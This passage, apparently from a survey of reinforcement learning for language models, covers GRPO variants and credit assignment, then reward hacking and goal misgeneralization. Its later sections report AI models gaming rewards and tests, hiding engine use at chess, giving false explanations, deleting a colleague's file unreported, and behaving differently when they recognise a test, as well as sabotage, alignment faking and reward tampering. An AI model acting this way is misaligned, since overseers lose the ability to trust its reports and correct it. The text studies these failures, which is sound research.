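One change is to discard groups in which every attempt gets the same result. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) does this and also gives no reward for format, on the grounds that such rewards can hinder exploration. Another change is to raise the limit on how much a token's probability can grow in one batch. Under a 20% limit, a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, which slows the spread of useful but rare choices. *AgentMath* (2025) uses a higher limit for this reason. All three papers drop the KL penalty.

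A third change, made in DAPO, is to average over all the tokens in the group at once. The original formula averages over the tokens of each attempt before averaging over attempts, so each token in a failed attempt of 10,000 tokens is penalized a tenth as much as one in a failed attempt of 1,000.

Another variant, Dr. GRPO, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. A group with one success in eight then pushes the model 44% as hard as an evenly split group, compared with 66% with the division. Dividing therefore gives more weight to questions that the model nearly always gets wrong or right. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) relates the three methods through this standard deviation.

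A controlled test shows most clearly how much these details matter when successes are rare. In *Target Policy Optimization*, Kaddour (2026) trained a small network from scratch to reverse a string made up of two symbols. The reward was 1 if the whole string was right and 0 otherwise. For a string of ten symbols, a random attempt has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, so at first fewer than 1% of groups of eight attempts contain a success.

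| Method | Wrong strings at length 7 | At length 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Target policy optimisation | 6.9% | 7.4% |
| GRPO | 14.5% | 50.4% |
| GRPO without the KL penalty | 66.6% | Over 95% |
| PPO | 12.0% | Over 95% |

Target policy optimisation uses the same groups and standardised scores as GRPO, but it first calculates a target probability for each attempt. It multiplies each attempt's old probability by e raised to the power of its score, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. In the group with 2 successes in 8, if all the attempts were equally likely at first, the target raises the successes' share of the probability from 25% to 77%. Training then moves the model towards the target and stops when it gets there, whereas GRPO has no such stopping point.

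Two changes from the newer recipes also made results worse in Kaddour's experiments. Dropping the KL penalty did serious damage, and so did ignoring groups with identical results, which raised GRPO's error from 6.3% to 29.7% in a test with strings of eight symbols. Kaddour's explanation is that the program went over each batch several times, and on the later passes these groups pulled the model back towards its earlier behaviour. A large pretrained model that sees each batch once may not need that pull. The results therefore don't show that DAPO's changes are mistakes, only that a setting that works for one kind of training may fail in another.

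On language models with 1.5 to 1.7 billion parameters, GRPO and the new method scored about the same on school mathematics, at 85% to 87%. On a graph-colouring puzzle, one model's score stayed near zero for 300 training steps with GRPO but reached about 0.96 out of 1 with the new method. Nobody has yet reported whether the advantage holds for much larger models.

### Scoring the end or scoring the steps

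Training can also score each step of the reasoning instead of checking only the final result. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO in which a learned model scores every step, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised scores from its own step to the end. The nineteen sound lines in the failed attempt can then receive credit even though the slip does not.

The best-known evidence for step scores comes from Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI. In 2023 they compared two kinds of reward model on competition mathematics, and the one trained on judgements of individual steps did significantly better than the one trained on final answers. But they used the reward models to pick the best of many finished answers, not to train the model that wrote them. Chen and colleagues add that the better reward model needed 800,000 human labels, which is far too many to collect for each new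 kind of task.

DeepSeek decided against learned reward models for reasoning, whether they scored steps or whole answers. In its experience, language models learned to exploit these scorers during large training runs, and retraining the scorers to keep up takes a lot of computing power. Chen and colleagues describe step scorers that are overconfident or that reward wrong steps because they look plausible. Adding up step scores also lets a model raise its total score by splitting the same reasoning into more steps. If each good step earns 0.5, three steps earn 1.5 and six earn 3.

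Final rewards also distinguish between individual steps more than GRPO's formula suggests. Suppose four of the eight attempts open by drawing a diagram, the other four by guessing a formula, and both successes used the diagram. The words that introduce the diagram get 2 × 1.73 − 2 × 0.58 = +2.3 in total, and the words that introduce the guess get 4 × −0.58 = −2.3. In effect, GRPO compares the two openings by how often they led to success. This works only for text that several attempts share, which in a long answer is seldom more than the first few lines.

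A model can also score itself. In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the agent writes a short assessment of its progress before each action. A positive assessment adds 0.1 to its reward, a negative one subtracts 0.1 and a neutral one adds nothing. An agent that assessed itself positively before each of 50 actions would collect 5 points, five times the reward for finishing the task. The researchers therefore introduced this reward only after 40 training steps and phased it out by step 80, so that the final policy would be optimized for the task itself.

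With a 4-billion-parameter model, this raised success on a set of simulated household chores from 86.7% to 96.9%. Success was 91.4% when the model wrote the assessments but earned no reward for them, so nearly half of the gain came from writing them.

When a question takes a single answer, many attempts and a reliable check of the final answer are usually enough to train the model. This also gives the model less to exploit than scoring each step would. The case for crediting individual steps is stronger when each attempt involves dozens of tool calls, because attempts then take a lot of computation and soon have little in common.

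### Finding credit within a long task

Suppose an agent makes 40 searches, finds the right document on the tenth and then misreads it. GRPO counts the failure against all 40 searches equally. Several methods from 2026 keep the final reward but add a correction for each action. They differ in where they get the information for that correction.

*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HCAPO, a method that uses hindsight to divide credit among a model's actions. It shows the model how a successful attempt ended, then measures how likely the model would have been to take each action if it had known that ending. Actions that look likely get more of the credit. The model only has to score existing text, which takes about 8% of the training time.

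Chakrabarti and Indurthi (2026), in *RELACE*, object that an action may look likely in hindsight only because it was always likely. Their method divides the action's probability with hindsight by its probability without it. The table shows how the two methods would weight an attempt with two actions, before any other adjustments.

| Action | Probability without hindsight | With hindsight | HCAPO weight | RELACE weight |
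|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for "shoes" | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.67 |
| Open the fourth result | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.33 |

HCAPO gives more credit to the obvious search, while RELACE gives more to the choice that becomes more likely once the outcome is known. RELACE then compares each action with others that the agent took from the same page in other attempts. In a simulated shop, the success rate was 79.4% with the division and 75.8% without it. Chakrabarti and Indurthi stress that the weights measure how relevant an action looks, and don't show that it caused the result.

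TRACE, which Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, developed for search agents, uses the correct answer instead. After each tool call, a frozen copy of the original model reads everything found so far and calculates the log-probability of the correct answer. The further this is below 0, the larger the remaining gap, and TRACE adds 0.1 to keep the gap above zero. The credit for a call is the logarithm of the old gap divided by the new one:

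| Tool call | Gap before | Gap after | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the right document | 4.1 | 2.1 | +0.67 |
| Repeats the search | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0 |
| Opens a misleading page | 2.1 | 3.1 | −0.39 |
| Total | 4.1 | 3.1 | +0.28 |

The total depends only on the first and last gaps, so the agent can't raise it by adding pointless searches. Potential-based shaping has the same property, but TRACE doesn't set the last potential to zero, so its credits can change which policy is best. The full method also spreads credit over several calls, so the intermediate gaps no longer cancel exactly. Tao and colleagues therefore keep the final reward as the main signal. Their scores were highest when the step credit had a moderate weight, and versions that looked too many calls ahead scored slightly lower than plain GRPO.

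A third source is the checker itself. A program that checks a purchase may test the type of product, the colour and the price separately, even though it reports a single score. *VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) links each test to the actions that affected it. If the agent buys the right shoes in the wrong colour, VICT attributes the failure to the choice of colour and not to the search that found the shoes. When the records don't link a test to any action, VICT makes no correction for it. The method resembles a reward machine, but its structure comes from code already written to score the task.

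As a control, Li and colleagues linked the tests to actions at random. The gain over GRPO nearly vanished, so the correct links matter. Rewarding the model for each test passed worked better than GRPO but worse than VICT.

Most of the experiments use ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as heating an object and putting it away, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. TRACE uses BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard search questions with a fixed collection of documents. The models are from Alibaba's Qwen family, and the scores are percentages of tasks solved.

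| Method | Benchmark | Model size (parameters) | GRPO | With the method | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HCAPO | ALFWorld | 7 billion | 77.6 | 91.4 | 13.8 |
| HCAPO | WebShop | 7 billion | 66.1 | 73.8 | 7.7 |
| RELACE | ALFWorld | 7 billion | 83.3 | 97.7 | 14.3 |
| RELACE | WebShop | 7 billion | 75.0 | 82.3 | 7.3 |
| VICT | ALFWorld | 7 billion | 77.6 | 93.7 | 16.1 |
| VICT | WebShop | 7 billion | 66.1 | 83.6 | 17.5 |
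| TRACE | BrowseComp-Plus | 4 billion | 30.0 | 35.6 | 5.6 |
| TRACE | BrowseComp-Plus | 30 billion | 36.4 | 42.6 | 6.2 |

These gains don't give a reliable ranking, because the GRPO scores differ between papers. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model on WebShop, GRPO scores 56.8% in the HCAPO and VICT papers and 71.4% in the RELACE paper. HCAPO itself scores 68.5% at that size, below the GRPO score in the RELACE paper. Tan and colleagues copied their baselines from different earlier papers than Chakrabarti and Indurthi did, so some of the apparent gain may come from differences in setup. TRACE's comparison is better controlled, since Tao and colleagues trained both versions on the same data with the same tools.

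The models are also small, and the tasks are artificial. In the RELACE paper, GPT-5.6, a commercial model not trained on WebShop, bought the right product only 25% of the time. Much of the small models' success probably comes from learning how this particular shop works. No one has shown that the gains carry over to the largest models or to jobs that take days.

For now, the choice of method depends mostly on what the designer has. TRACE needs a short known answer. VICT needs a checker that a programmer can break into parts, which took Li and colleagues 6.5 to 11.5 hours for each set of tasks. The hindsight methods need neither, but they rely on the model's own judgement of its actions, which may be poor in a small model.

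### New abilities or better use of old ones

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training teaches a model anything new. Some think it only makes the model more likely to produce good answers it could already produce occasionally. Researchers usually test this with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

As an extreme example, suppose that a model has a 1% chance of solving each of 100 problems on any attempt. After training, it always solves 50 of them and never solves the rest. Its score with one attempt per problem has risen from 1% to 50%, but its score with 1,000 attempts has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%.

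Some studies suggest that training on final results makes a model use its existing abilities more reliably without adding new ones. *DeepSeekMath* reported that training made the model's most common answer correct more often but did not improve pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. It concluded that training had made good answers more frequent without adding basic ability. In 2025 Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University compared several trained models with their base models. The trained models did better when each model had one attempt per problem, but the base models solved more problems when each had enough attempts. In search, Tao and colleagues found that TRACE raised their smaller model from 7.2% to 35.6% without any demonstrations. They take this as a sign that the base model already had the skills and needed to learn how to combine them.

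The mechanism also favours this view, at least within one batch, since GRPO can reinforce only what the model has already written.

That argument is weaker over many batches, because a model that has learned the first half of a solution can find second halves that it would almost never have reached before. AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to superhuman play in this way. *DeepSeek-R1* similarly claims that training language models on final answers alone lets them develop reasoning strategies beyond the ones in human examples. Its competition scores don't settle whether this is true, because they don't show how often the base model would have succeeded with thousands of attempts.

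Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia tested this more directly in 2025. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual, on a wide mix of tasks. On some tasks, it succeeded where the base model had failed in every attempt. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) helps reconcile the findings. It used synthetic problems, so the researchers knew exactly what the model had already been trained on. Reinforcement learning raised pass@128 only when the earlier training had left room for improvement and the new problems were just beyond what the model could already do.

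Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k scores. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one about 63% of the time. A base model that catches up with its trained version after hundreds of attempts may partly be guessing, and the only way to tell is to check its reasoning.

The evidence suggests that short training on problems a model sometimes solves mostly makes it more reliable, while long training on steadily harder problems can enable it to solve new ones. These experiments used models much weaker than today's best, so they don't show how far such training can extend a model's abilities. Developers who count the base model's successes before training should also read the passing solutions to see how many were guesses.

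## Testing what the trained system pursues

If a trained agent does its job badly, the record of its rewards alone doesn't show why. The agent may have failed to learn, the reward may have been wrong, or the agent may have learned to pursue something that happened to accompany the reward in training.

| Diagnosis | Reward in training | Result in training | In a new setting | What to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
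| Learning failed | Low | Poor | Poor | The training method |
| The reward was wrong | High | Poor, at least once the agent finds the flaw | Reward stays high, result is poor | The reward |
| The agent learned another goal | High | Good | The agent acts competently, but reward and result are both poor | The range of training situations |

The designer can tell failed learning from a wrong reward by taking a run they would be happy with, such as a person's, and calculating the reward it would have earned. If that run earns more than the agent's, the reward favours the right behaviour and the agent hasn't learned it. If it earns less, the reward is wrong, and better learning will make the behaviour worse.

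To check for a wrongly learned goal, the designer can separate things that always came together in training and see which one the agent follows. The designer should keep calculating the written reward during this test. If the reward stays high while the result is poor, the reward is badly specified. If it drops while the agent still acts skillfully, the agent is pursuing a different goal.

### A high score for the wrong behaviour

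In 2016 OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The researchers used those points as the reward, expecting that a high score would require finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20% higher than human players. The fault was in the reward, because circling earned more points than finishing the race.

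Reward hacking of this kind is an instance of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Suppose a robot's reward is the number of parcels it drops off per hour, but the designer wants them to arrive intact. If the robot drops off v parcels per hour, each parcel has a v/20 chance of breaking.

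| Parcels per hour (the reward) | Broken | Intact parcels per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 3.75 |
| 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 15 | 75% | 3.75 |
| 20 | 100% | 0 |

Up to ten parcels per hour, a higher reward goes with a better result, so a designer who tested only slow robots would conclude that the reward worked well.

In 2022 Joar Skalse and colleagues proved that when an agent can choose among all possible policies, including random ones, some change of policy will almost always raise the return under the written reward and lower it under the true one. The only exceptions are when both rewards rank all policies identically or one of them treats all policies as equal. Training may not find the harmful change, and a weak learner often won't, so a reward that worked for one agent may fail for a more capable one.

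### The right reward and the wrong goal

CoinRun is a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agents often avoided every obstacle, ran past the coin and continued to the end of the level.

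The reward was correct, since the agent received it only for getting the coin. But "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward in every training level, so the rewards did not favour either goal. Langosco and colleagues distinguished failures of skill, where the agent died or got stuck, from cases where it had learned the wrong goal and reached the end without the coin. The second kind of failure became rarer as they placed the coin at random in more of the training levels.

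"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" also reports a similar problem in a maze where agents collected keys to open chests. Only the chests earned a reward, but keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key worked well. When keys were plentiful, the agents still collected more than they could use.

The same test is harder to run on a language model, because nobody can list everything that accompanied the reward in training. In Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The objective was to get high scores from reward models by exploiting their known biases. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth team failed; like customers and most outside testers, it could only converse with the model.

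### Cheating at chess, or an unclear objective?

Some recent chess tests show how hard it can be to decide whether a model is hacking its reward. They follow *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025), in which researchers told language models to win against a chess engine. Reasoning models such as o1-preview and DeepSeek-R1 often hacked the game by default, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after being told that normal play wouldn't work.

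In 2026 the research group Goodhart Labs told OpenAI's Astra model that it was being tested on its ability to play chess and that only a win would score. The opponent was Stockfish, an engine far stronger than any human. A service on the same computer, not mentioned in the instructions, could recommend moves. Astra used the service in 18 of 20 games.

Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, repeated the test in November. Astra used the engine in all 20 games, won 19 and drew one, and never mentioned the engine in its final report. Hoang then linked the words "your own ability" to a short definition, which required the decisions to come from the model's own thinking but didn't forbid the engine. In the five games with the definition, Astra didn't use the engine and lost every time. If the definition made no difference, the chance that the five games without the engine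 would be exactly the five with the definition is 1 in 53,130.

Hoang next tried 41 other wordings three times each and retested the best five on ten new games, which avoids the optimiser's curse. Changing only "your ability" to "your own reasoning" reduced engine use to one game in ten.

Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably count them as part of its ability, and that failing to infer an unstated rule is different from breaking a known one. The commenter Brendan Long replied that a system that needs such precise wording is dangerous. Although a researcher can try 41 prompts and keep the one that works, a user needs to know beforehand that the system will do what they meant.

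Both points hold. The definition changed Astra's behaviour even though points still came only from winning, so Astra wasn't set on winning by any available means. The original instructions were a poor objective because they rewarded a win and conveyed the purpose of the test in only a single phrase. But a careful human player would have asked about the engine, or at least reported using it. The dispute matters more for judging the model than for the designer's next step, since the objective needs rewriting either way.

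The result also depends on the setup. echohive's *Astra Chess Reward Hacking* describes a rerun with different software and less reasoning, in which GPT-6 Astra used the engine in only three of ten games. One of those three agents announced that it would use it. After a 95-word agreement about honesty that didn't mention chess engines, none of ten agents used the engine, and all ten lost.

### How often models cheat

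A single task can be ambiguous, so a cheating rate should cover many tasks. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios that the company keeps private so that developers can't train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how the scenarios span 11 environments and how the company ran each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, crossing a boundary, and reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent assigned to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using and didn't report it.

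| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little, because the uncertainty range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the top and the bottom is far too large to be due to chance. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private ones to developers.

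Cheating rates can vary greatly between sets of tasks. Gray Swan scored Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 equally, but *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports cheating in about 10% of runs for Fable 5.2 and 30% for Opus 5.5 on a benchmark that Goodhart Labs was still building. A cheating rate is useful for comparing models on the same tasks, but it doesn't predict how often a model will cheat on a user's own tasks.

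The measured rate of cheating also depends on how closely testers look. The US standards agency NIST describes "solution contamination", where an agent solves a task with information it wasn't supposed to have. NIST warns that its figures count only detected cases and may miss others. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, notes that NIST had found cheating in 0.3% of the logs from Cybench, a set of cybersecurity exercises. Kouremetis audited each of 1,518 attempts by 22 models. Without instructions against cheating, models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% honestly, so 37% of the passes involved cheating. For some models, the pass rate was up to five times the honest rate.

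Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that all five models in the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests cheated, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. Asking a model whether it cheated is therefore a poor check. The institute uses a language model to review each attempt, and treats the resulting counts of cheating as lower bounds because the reviewer can miss cases.

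### What else a model learns when it learns to cheat

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study of whether reward hacking stays confined to the tasks where a model learns it. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about possible hacks, such as ending a program early so that the tests appear to pass. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on real coding tasks that Anthropic had used before and knew could be hacked.

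The model learned to hack its reward, as expected. According to Anthropic's summary, quoted in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, other bad behaviour appeared at the same point in training. The model considered malicious goals, cooperated with bad actors and pretended to be aligned. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it sabotaged the work 12% of the time, although none of the training tasks had rewarded sabotage.

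Further training with human feedback on ordinary conversations only partly fixed this. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that the model then behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned on tasks where it acted as an agent. The article interprets this as the model behaving well when observed. A simpler explanation is that the extra training covered only conversations, much as the CoinRun training always put the coin in the same place.

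Three remedies worked: preventing the hacking, using more varied safety training, and telling the model during training that hacking was acceptable. The third, which the researchers call inoculation prompting, reduced the other misalignment by 75% to 90%, although the model hacked as much as before. Their favoured explanation is that pretraining text links cheating with other bad conduct, so a model that learns to cheat against instructions also starts to behave badly in general. Permission to hack would break that link. The rewards were the same with and without permission, so they can't alone have determined what the model learned to pursue.

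### Does training make a system seek reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argued that people are wrong to assume an agent trained by reinforcement learning will want reward. In a policy gradient method, the reward sets the size of a change to the network's parameters. The agent needn't observe or represent the reward. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing information about rubbish and bins when the reward arrives, so training strengthens the processes that recognise rubbish and move it. The robot has no reason to seize the button, because what it learned didn't involve the button.

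CoinRun fits Turner's account, since the agents ran to the right even when that earned no reward. In 2023 Turner and colleagues examined a network from Langosco's experiments that had learned to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always near the top right corner. In other mazes, the trained agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers found parts of the network that tracked the cheese, and could steer the agent elsewhere by changing the activity in those parts.

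The opposing argument is that training should favour a system that aims for reward over one that aims for what the designer wanted, because a written reward never quite matches the designer's intention and the first system scores higher wherever the two differ. This requires a network that can represent the reward process, which a small maze-running network can't do. A language model has learned about graders and tests from text, and may reason about them during training. If that reasoning leads to higher scores, training strengthens it, just as it strengthens rubbish recognition in Turner's robot.

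In Anthropic's 2024 study of reward tampering, a model trained on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks edited the code for its own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials. A model without that training never did so in 100,000 trials.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested the question more directly. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented articles, news reports and textbooks. For one copy, the documents said that graders reward a certain coding style and that another authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite style. For the other copy, the two preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculated

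```
grader gap = rate of the style in the copy where the grader favours it
           − rate of the style in the copy where the grader opposes it
```

If the first copy uses the style 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 percentage points. The test sets the grader against another authority because a model might otherwise adopt the style just from reading about it, or from inferring that users like it too.

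They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at several stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The grader gap grew as training went on, while gaps between the other authorities stayed near zero. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that the task required. Whether the documents said that graders reward honesty had little effect on promise-keeping early in training but a strong effect late in training.

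To check the method, Højmark and colleagues measured a model that other researchers had trained to hack rewards. Its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. But they point out that reward hacking and reward-seeking are different. A model can learn a narrow trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about graders, and a model that does reason about graders can behave well as long as it believes they reward good behaviour.

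This is good evidence that training can make a model's behaviour depend on its beliefs about the grader. It doesn't show that reward is the model's final aim, because a model might please the grader to protect some other goal, and the measurement can't distinguish the two. In a comment under *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one researcher recalls that a common early reaction to o3's reasoning was that the model only sought reward in each episode and was therefore less worrying. The test with the promise suggests that such a model is no less worrying, because it is honest only while it expects honesty to be rewarded.

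These results are consistent with Turner's account of the mechanism, in which training strengthens whatever processes lead to high scores. However, the conclusion that trained agents won't aim at reward does not hold in general. In a game-playing network, the strengthened processes concern coins and cheese, while in a language model they can include predictions about the grader. A designer can't tell from the training method which processes were strengthened, and has to measure this in the trained system.

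### Does a trained model have a utility function?

If an agent's choices obey the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, some utility function describes them, whether or not anything inside the agent computes it. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to find one for language models. They asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a sum of money or saving a number of lives. They asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, then fitted a bell curve of utilities to each outcome, with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

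```
P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))
```

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If A's mean is higher by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose A about 84% of the time. This formula is closely related to the Bradley–Terry formula, but fitting it also estimates how variable the choices about each outcome are.

The formula fitted larger models' choices better. Their preferences had fewer cycles like the one that cost Gustafsson's professor $60, and the utility of a lottery was closer to the average utility of its outcomes. In open-ended questions, the largest models picked the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Some of the utilities were disturbing. GPT-4o's choices implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States, although it would not normally say so.

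Later critics questioned whether such answers measure anything stable. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell tested survey methods for measuring models' values. They found that results varied greatly with question format and that small changes in method could change the conclusion.

Mazeika and colleagues correct for order bias by asking each question with the options in both orders. If a model always picks the first option, each option gets 50%, which the formula treats as indifference. This removes the bias but doesn't distinguish a considered tie from a habit of picking the first answer. Forced choices also make a model with no opinion pick something, and a slight lean caused by the wording then looks like a preference. Across many questions, these leans can add up to an exchange rate between lives.

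A utility function should also predict what the model does when it has tools and a task, not only how it answers questions. In the chess tests, a few words in the instructions reduced Astra's use of the engine from 20 games in 20 to one in ten. A fixed utility for "winning with the engine" can't explain that unless the outcome's description includes the wording of the instructions. Including it risks making the theory fit any behavior, as adding regret to Allais's outcomes did. Utilities fitted to a model's choices are a useful summary of how it answers one kind of question. They would be evidence of a goal if they also predicted its actions under new wording and in unfamiliar tasks, but researchers have barely tested this.

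### Checks the agent doesn't see

The standard defence against reward hacking is to judge success with a measure that isn't used in training. For example, a programming agent can train on one set of tests while its developers evaluate it on another. If its score rises on the first set and falls on the second, the reward is at fault. The second set stops being independent if the agent is trained on it. It also loses independence if developers repeatedly choose the version that scores best on it, because this gradually tunes the agent to those tests as well.

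Another method is to plant exploitable flaws in an agent's tasks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this for a set of computer tasks, with flaws designed so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. No human or language model has to judge each attempt, but the method catches only the planted hacks.

Reviewing what an agent actually did can catch the others. When peralice first looked at Fable 5.2's attempts, the model's explanations were so convincing that the grader seemed to have wrongly flagged them as cheating. Comparing the explanations with the code showed that the explanations were false.

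Instructions don't reliably prevent cheating. In Kouremetis's tests, strict warnings reduced cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and four cheated more than before. Some of the cheating also shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure.

Catching a cheat may not stop it from spreading. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see their teammates' work. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated before seeing anyone else's work. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% cheated. Developers who run teams of agents should therefore remove rejected cheats from the shared record instead of just labelling them.

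All these checks become less informative if the agent behaves differently when it recognises a test. In one of peralice's tests, adding a line that called the task a benchmark of agent behaviour reduced Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used only one task, and peralice calls it tentative.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses similar evidence from inside a related model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic audited. In 43% of the transcripts, a reviewing model linked internal signs of test awareness to a choice Mythos made. The published results don't show whether those choices were better or worse than they would otherwise have been. Running the same task with and without signs of a test, as peralice did, would help to answer that.

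### Stopping before the reward fails

When a reward is roughly right, the designer can use it gently. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the benefit in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judges, trained smaller reward models on its ratings, and optimised language models against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. When the system simply picked the best of n answers, the gain in the large model's score followed

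```
gain = d × (α − βd),   where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)
```

Here d measures how far picking the best answer moves the system from its original behaviour, and α and β depend on the reward model. The curve has the same shape as the count of intact parcels.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.2. The gain then peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to picking from about 1,400 answers. Picking from 16 already gives a gain of 0.99, or 79% of the maximum, so stopping early loses little of the gain. DeepSeek used its learned reward models only briefly for a similar reason. But the designer needs an independent measure of success to find the peak. Stopping early also can't correct a reward that favours the wrong behaviour from the start, and it doesn't address a wrongly learned goal.

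### Treating the stated reward as evidence

The remaining approach changes how the agent uses its reward. In inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, the agent treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. It assumes that the designer chose a reward that worked well in the training environment, and applies Bayes' rule:

```
P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward)
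```

The first term on the right is proportional to exp(β × the true return of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training), where β measures how carefully the designer chose that reward.

Suppose a designer trained a delivery robot in a yard with kerbs and included no penalty for climbing them, so the robot climbed them. Climbing is worth 1 if kerbs are harmless and 0 if they damage parcels. With a penalty, the robot would have gone round, which is worth 0.9 in both cases. If β is 5 and the designer considered only these two rewards, the chance of leaving out the penalty is 62% if kerbs are harmless and 1.1% if they damage parcels. Starting from even odds, the robot should assign a 98% probability to kerbs being harmless.

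The yard had no ice, so a penalty for ice would have changed nothing in training, and its absence is no evidence that ice is safe. Suppose the robot starts with a 10% suspicion that crossing ice will lose 1 point, an expected loss of 0.1 points. If a detour loses only 0.05 points, the robot should take it. A robot that took the written reward literally would drive straight across. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this idea on small grids where lava appeared only after the designer had chosen the reward. Agents that planned cautiously over the possible true rewards mostly avoided the lava.

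Stuart Russell, one of Hadfield-Menell's collaborators, has centred his proposals for safe AI on a broader version of the idea, called an assistance game. In this game, a person and a machine share one reward function, but only the person knows it. The machine has to learn it from what the person says and does, and its uncertainty about the reward function gives it a reason to accept correction.

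Suppose a robot assigns a plan a 60% chance of being worth 1 to its user and a 40% chance of being worth −1. Acting at once has an expected utility of 0.2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot instead lets the user decide, and the user stops only bad plans, its expected utility is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. Deferring is best because the user's decision reflects information the robot lacks.

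The advantage of deferring depends on the person's judgement. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e, deferring is worth 0.6(1 − e) − 0.4e = 0.6 − e. When e exceeds 0.4, the robot does better by ignoring the person. The advantage also disappears if the robot becomes certain of the goal, which is dangerous if it is certain of the wrong one. In 2018 Ryan Carey showed that a robot whose starting assumptions exclude the true goal may have no reason to obey a shutdown command.

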